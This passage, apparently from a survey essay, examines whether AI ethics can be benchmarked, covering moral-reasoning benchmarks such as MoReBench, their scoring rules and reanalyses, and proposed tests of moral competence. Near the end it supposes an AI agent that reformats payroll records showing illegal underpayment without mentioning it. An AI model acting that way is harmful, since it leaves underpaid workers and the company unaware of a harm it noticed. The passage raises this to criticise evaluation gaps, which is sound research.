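One reply is that an answer key does not need moral facts, since a model can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras even though unicorns do not exist. LaCroix and Luccioni answer, in the 2025 version of their paper, that the pictures are real and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. They say that without moral facts, researchers could collect accurate data only on things like preferences and conventions. They accept that a benchmark of social conventions may be possible, but deny that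 it would measure ethics.

This answer concedes a good deal, because scoring requires an agreed standard but not necessarily an objective one. Spelling is a convention, for example, yet a spelling test has correct answers. LaCroix grants a similar point to an anti-realist who says that public acceptance is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. He calls this true but beside the point, because researchers often present their scores as more than a measure of public acceptance.

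Anti-realists can still make moral judgements. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, for example, thinks that morality comes from human attitudes, but that people can properly call some moral views better than others. Someone who shares this view could defend an answer key by moral argument, without claiming that its answers are facts independent of human attitudes.

It remains disputed whether a high score on clear cases reflects anything about ethics beyond convention. A realist can argue that wide agreement among thoughtful people is evidence of moral facts, while an anti-realist can explain the same agreement by upbringing and shared interests. Running more benchmarks will not settle this, because both sides expect the same scores. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements can change with the wording of a question, which is a problem for both sides. An AI adviser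 based on those judgements may treat such biases as facts or preserve them as attitudes.

The choice of label has practical consequences. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that trains a self-driving car on the Moral Machine's data, scores well on the same data and advertises the car as more ethical than its competitor's. Buyers would then trust the car because of a claim that the score does not support.

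### Would rare cases rule out every benchmark?

LaCroix and Luccioni's last objection is that there are too many possible situations for any test to include. A model that millions of people use will eventually face situations that its developers never imagined.

Random tests seldom reveal rare failures, as Carlini and colleagues noted about robustness. If one conversation in a million triggers terrible behaviour, a test of 3,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a billion conversations would include about 1,000 such cases.

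The same objection applies to benchmarks for medical diagnosis or recognising pedestrians, which also miss rare cases. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the stakes are different, since a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose a game. But the stakes are also high in medical diagnosis, where a missed tumour can be fatal. The objection shows that no benchmark can certify a model as ethical in every situation, but it does not rule out using one to estimate how often models fail in common situations, or to compare them on that basis.

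### Ranking at the extremes

Disputes about the foundations of ethics matter less when two models differ extremely. Suppose two models are identical except that one tells anyone who asks how to poison a neighbour and the other refuses. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would all prefer the model that refuses. LaCroix and Luccioni note that different theories often recommend the same action, though possibly for different reasons.

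A ranking is fairly safe when every ethical theory that people take seriously ranks the models in the same order, just as it is when one model does better on every test. An error theorist would deny that a model that refuses a request is "more ethical" than one that complies, but could still want the first model on the market instead of the second.

This kind of ranking is useful for excluding bad models but not for choosing among good ones. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) reports that language models are approaching the maximum score on benchmarks of moral values, and that some may have seen the questions in training. Harder questions could separate the models again, but moral theories often disagree on those questions.

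### Fit with stated values

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because people will then naturally ask whose values they are. In the 2022 version they suggest claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". A hospital, for instance, might state that competent adults may refuse treatment, and then test whether a model that drafts advice for doctors respects their refusals. The test would have correct answers whether or not moral facts exist.

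LaCroix and Luccioni's proposal to benchmark fit with values is open to at least one of their own objections to benchmarking ethics. If rare situations made it impossible to benchmark ethics, they would also make it impossible to benchmark fit with values. The proposal also rests on their claim that values are "unambiguously relative", which a moral realist might reject. But it needs only the weaker claim that people's values differ, which the Moral Machine shows.

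A more serious limitation is that a model can score perfectly against terrible values. A high score is morally reassuring only if the values are defensible, and choosing them is a moral decision. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that careless choices could marginalise some schools of ethical thought, especially since a few cultures dominate AI development. Stating the values lets outsiders see the choice and object to it, but does not solve this problem.

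Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish predicting how a population would judge a question from correctly applying a named moral theory. They write the first task as P(j | q, π), the probability of judgement j given question q and population π. The second requires a judgement and a valid justification from the theory's principles. In the footbridge case, a model predicting public opinion should predict that most people would refuse to push the man, while a model applying a simple form of utilitarianism should answer that pushing him is right.

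Both tasks can have correct answers even if nobody knows which moral view is true. But Kierans and colleagues find that researchers lack shared data on what each theory implies in particular cases, so every benchmark uses its own interpretation. A model could therefore do well on one benchmark's version of utilitarianism and badly on another's.

### Keeping or averaging disagreement

Even within one population, people often disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 people judge an action to be wrong. Model A always answers "wrong", and model B answers "wrong" 60% of the time. One scoring rule counts how often a model gives the majority's answer. Another takes 100% minus the gap between the model's share of "wrong" answers and the public's share.

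| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority | 100% | 60% |
| Match with the spread of opinion | 60% | 100% |

Which rule is better depends on the model's purpose. A researcher who wants to simulate public opinion needs model B. A website that removes offensive posts needs consistent decisions, and model B would treat identical posts differently. Someone who asks for moral advice might benefit most from a model that explains why people disagree, but neither rule gives credit for such explanations.

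Averages can also hide disagreement between communities. If 90% of one community and 30% of another consider an action wrong, a sample with equal numbers from each gives 60%, which describes neither community. If four-fifths of the annotators come from the first community, the figure rises to 78% although nobody has changed their mind. Some annotators disagree because they misread the question or imagine different circumstances, and others because they have different values. Correcting misunderstandings improves the data, but removing real differences in values makes the public look more united than it is. Researchers should therefore keep each person's answer, reasons and relevant background, and publish any average as a summary of that data.

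ETHICS removes most disagreement from its main tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 contentious examples to see whether models could recognise them. The models tested in 2020 did poorly, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that newer models matched human judgements on real-life dilemmas when most people agreed, but did not capture the range of views when people were divided.

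Some tests don't need a correct verdict. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model identifies the same moral considerations after a story is changed in ways that should make no moral difference. If a model identifies a broken promise in a story about a colleague but misses it when only the colleague's name changes, people can recognise the fault whatever they think of the promise. However, a model can be consistent and still make the same moral mistake every time. Test designers also have to decide which changes are morally irrelevant, and people may disagree when a change involves something like family ties or nationality.

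## What do scores for moral reasoning show?

People who disagree about what to do in a dilemma can often agree on what a good answer would discuss. For example, advice to a doctor about a dying patient should mention the patient's wishes, whichever treatment it recommends. Researchers have used this idea to score moral reasoning without deciding which verdicts are correct.

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 dilemmas for *MoReBench* and had 53 experts in moral philosophy write a rubric for each. In 59% of the dilemmas the model advises a person, and in the rest it makes the decision itself, for example as an AI that distributes medical supplies. Each rubric has between 20 and 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018. Criteria are weighted from +3 for an essential point to −3 for a serious fault. The researchers told the experts to avoid relying on any moral theory and to include only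 points that most good answers would make. A second expert reviewed each rubric. About 83% of the experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so the rubrics reflect a fairly narrow range of backgrounds.

A model judge, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. On 100 dilemmas, it matched one expert's decisions about as well as a second expert did, with F1 scores of 77% and 75%.

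### From a rubric to a score

In one dilemma, a Himalayan expedition has a single chance to collect valuable medical data, but a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. The leader must decide whether to push on or turn back. The table shows how four of the 20 criteria apply to an imaginary answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers that Alex's illness may signal danger for the others | +3 | Yes | 3 |
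| Considers that turning back may cost the team its funding | +2 | No | 0 |
| States clearly whether to push on or turn back | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with a colleague | −3 | No | 3 |

An answer earns credit for meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one. If w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 when the answer earns the credit and 0 when it does not, then

score = 100 × Σ(|w| × c) / Σ|w|

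The answer in the table scores 9/11, or 82. If it also recommended leaving Alex behind, it would score 6/11, or 55.

The formula printed in the paper codes each criterion as −1 or +1, which would give scores between −100 and 100 and reduce the first answer's score to 64. The formula above uses 0 or 1 instead, which matches the scale from 0 to 100 described in the paper's text. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) describes the scoring the same way, and the published results fit it.

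A blank answer would score 12 on the full expedition rubric and about 10 on the whole benchmark, because it avoids every fault. This makes one of the main findings less impressive. The models' final answers satisfied 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 65% of those about weighing considerations against each other. A blank answer would satisfy both of the expedition rubric's criteria about avoiding harmful advice.

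### How much does length matter?

Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so Chiu and colleagues also publish a second score, which divides the first by the model's average response length in thousands of characters. They scored both the final answers and the reasoning that models write before answering, using 500 of the dilemmas and keeping the other 500 private. The table shows six of the 14 models, all from 2025.

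| Model | Score for reasoning | Score for answers | Average length of answers (characters) | Answers, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 69.8 | 77.6 | 5,995 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0 | 75.6 | 4,802 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 74.3 | 6,098 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 4,019 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 65.5 | 2,274 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 2,069 | 30.6 |

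Dividing scores by answer length moves Claude Sonnet 4's answers from last of the 14 to first. This correction is harsh, since an answer twice as long has to score twice as much to get the same result. It also fails for very short answers. A model that replied to every dilemma with the same irrelevant 50-character sentence would score about 10 before the correction and about 200 after it, more than six times Claude Sonnet 4's corrected score. Asking every model for answers of the same length would give a fairer comparison.

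The scores for reasoning are even harder to compare, because companies with closed models tend to release only a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.3 for its answers and 36.1 for its reasoning, but the second score may be low because the summary lacked detail.

Chiu and colleagues also report that scores on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge did not predict scores for moral reasoning. The correlations for models' reasoning were between −0.25 and 0.22. But with only 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one above 0.6. Even a low correlation would not show that the benchmark measures moral reasoning. Ren and colleagues made the same point about safety benchmarks in general.

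In a companion set of 150 dilemmas, models had to apply one of five moral theories. Their reasoning averaged 66 for Kant's ethics and 65 for utilitarianism, but 57 for a theory that defines moral rules as those self-interested people would agree to in a negotiation. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do better with the first two because academic writing discusses them more.

### Essays for opposite conclusions

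MoReBench's rubrics are meant not to favour one verdict over another. To check this, Chiu and colleagues took 30 dilemmas and had six experts write essays of low, medium and high quality, each defending a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusions. All the essays were about 500 words long. Scores differed significantly between the three levels of quality, but the two sets of high-quality essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.56).

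The similar averages are weaker evidence of neutrality than they seem. Even if each rubric gave 20 extra points to one of the two conclusions, the averages would still be roughly equal, because the researchers assigned conclusions at random and each set would contain about half of the favoured essays. The size of the gap between the two essays on each dilemma would be a better test, but the paper gives only the averages.

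The essays also provide a rough human benchmark, although the experts wrote about only 30 of the dilemmas. If the essays and the models' answers were scored on the same scale, the experts' best essays, at 53 and 55, scored lower than the answers of all 14 models. Length doesn't fully explain the gap, since Claude Sonnet 4's answers scored 63 and were shorter than a typical 500-word essay. The score probably measures how many points an answer covers, while a good essay develops a few of them. This is a more likely explanation than that language models reason better about ethics than moral philosophers do.

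### Asking models to write the rubrics

Chiu and colleagues concluded that the leading models were lacking in moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar disagreed in June 2026, arguing that a model may leave considerations out of an answer because it chose to concentrate on others, not because it missed them. The experts had instead been asked to list everything a good answer should include. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task. Each model wrote a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas, and the MoReBench judge decided whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

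| Model | Human rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score for the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The three large models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human rubrics by weight. But Llama 3.1 8B, an old model with 8 billion parameters, captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify the considerations that matter, but differ from large ones in how well they organise them in an answer.

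Another explanation is that the test is too easy. Seven of the 20 criteria in the expedition rubric, with about a third of the total weight, would suit almost any dilemma. They include weighing at least two competing values and stating a clear conclusion. A model could capture these without understanding anything about mountaineering or Alex. The judge could also look for a match among 20 or more items. Zhu and Lazar do not report a control that compares each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If these mismatched rubrics captured 60%, for example, most of the 86% would come from generic criteria.

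The result depends heavily on the method of matching. When they compared the wording of the criteria by computer, across all 500 public dilemmas, only 53.5% of the distinct points in the human rubrics had a close match in the models' rubrics. This method misses matches between points that are worded very differently, so it probably understates the overlap. Whatever the true figure is, the capture rate is a poor way to rank models, because it hardly separates models whose answers score 15 or more points apart.

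In 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points found only in the rubrics of 11 models and 2,542 found only in the human rubrics, a ratio of 2.26. They chose dilemmas where the human rubrics had the most unmatched points, which should have favoured the humans. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting concrete steps. Without this category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. On consequences, harms and benefits, the human rubrics had slightly more unique points, 917 to 878. Some models also wrote longer rubrics. GPT-5.4, which wrote the longest, had a ratio of 4.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rubrics were about as long as the human ones, had a ratio of 1.6.

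### Did the experts break their own rule?

The benchmark's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that failed, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. One criterion, for example, required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires only the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on future treatment.

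The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with each model gaining between 16.8 and 20.8 points. This supports Zhu and Lazar's claim that the original scores understated what models can do, since an answer should not lose marks for omitting one optional argument.

The size of the rise is less certain. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three model judges that Zhu and Lazar tried on a sample. All three judges agreed that a criterion broke the rule in only 23.8% of cases for human-written criteria, still well above the 5.8% for model-written ones. Language models may also prefer criteria written in their own style.

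The rewriting may also have gone too far. Zhu and Lazar rescored five models on the changed and unchanged criteria separately. The models scored 84% to 88% on the unchanged criteria, which had passed the check. On the changed criteria, their scores rose from 52% to 59% before the rewriting to 94% to 97% after it, so the new criteria were easier than the unchanged ones. If the models had scored about the same on both, the rise would have been roughly a quarter smaller.

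On the revised benchmark, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A high score is evidence that a model covers the points most good answers share. It does not show which models reason best, because those points cannot distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

### Performance and competence

Even if a model lists every relevant consideration, the list may have little to do with how it reaches its verdict. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations".

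A model that condemns every lie to a spouse would do well on stories about affairs and debts, but it would also condemn a lie that keeps a birthday party secret. A competent model would judge the party lie differently because the purpose of a lie matters, and it would not change its verdict if the lie were told on Tuesday instead of Monday. Such a model is more likely to behave well in situations that nobody has tested, because it responds to the right considerations.

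Some evidence suggests that irrelevant features of a question can change models' moral judgements. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, Haas and colleagues describe a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical moral questions, depending on whether they chose from a list of options or wrote a short reply. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. As with other tests, part of such an effect could come from how researchers extract and mark the answers. A list of options may also leave out the qualified reply a model would otherwise give. But neither explanation would justify a model reversing its verdict when only the layout of the question changes.

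Haas and colleagues propose several kinds of test:

- New dilemmas that are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data, including ones designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a tangled set of family relationships.
- The same dilemma in different wordings and formats, to check that the verdict stays the same.
- Versions of a dilemma that swap morally relevant and irrelevant details, to check that only the relevant ones change the verdict.
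- Tests specific to particular cultures, since moral norms vary.

Researchers need to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details in test scenarios. If a test changes only irrelevant details, such as the day of the week, a model that labels every lie as wrong would pass without taking the circumstances of the lie into account.

Chiu and colleagues instead replaced the reasoning of three models with an expert's essay before each model chose between the two options. The models switched from their original choice 81% to 92% of the time when the essay argued against it, and at most 10% of the time when the essay supported it. The text before an answer can therefore strongly influence the verdict, but this doesn't prove that a model's own reasons produce its verdicts. A model that adopts the conclusion of whichever essay it has just read is also not obviously competent.

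Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, told UAB Reporter that he did not think current systems had moral competence, but said future ones might. The paper's proposed tests could count against competence more easily than establish it, because a model might pass them all and still fail on the next unusual case.

### Noticing what matters

MoReBench's dilemmas average 195 words and state the relevant facts outright. The expedition story mentions that turning back would endanger the team's funding and reputations, and the rubric gives two points for considering each. A model can earn these points by repeating what it has just read, without first having to notice what matters, as people must in real life.

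In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave six models and a group of ordinary people 12 short moral stories from earlier research. They asked them to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people compared pairs of responses without being told who had written them. No model did significantly worse than the people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying relevant features.

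The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 unpublished stories that had less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. This time no model was significantly better than the human responses at identifying relevant features, and three were worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most. The researchers' estimates imply that people would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time for the published stories but 41% of the time for the new ones.

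Familiar stories and helpful wording may therefore have inflated the models' earlier results. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, because the new stories differed in both respects. The researchers also compared each model's first response with the best of several human responses to each story, so the human responses were better than a typical person's. Most judges lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second, which could explain part of the change. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

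In the second experiment, professional philosophers' responses did no better than those of ordinary people. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help in ways that untrained judges do not recognise. The second explanation would also be a reason for caution about studies in which people prefer a model's moral advice to an expert's.

Even this experiment told the models to look for morally relevant features, an instruction that an AI agent at work doesn't get. Suppose a company asks an agent to reformat its payroll records, which show that some staff are paid less than the legal minimum. The agent might discuss the ethics of this well if asked, yet reformat the records without mentioning the underpayment.

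Researchers have rarely tested for this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. By their count, only one required models to pick out what mattered from a raw stream of information. Three tested whether a model knows when it needs more information, and none tested whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis of its verdicts. By contrast, 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer. Lazar also worked on the study with Kilov and on the more optimistic reanalysis of MoReBench, which limits its claims to carefully written dilemmas.

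Snoswell and colleagues would replace most reference answers with a standard of reasonableness. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Consistency is the easiest of these to measure. The acceptable range is harder because deciding where it ends is itself a moral judgement.
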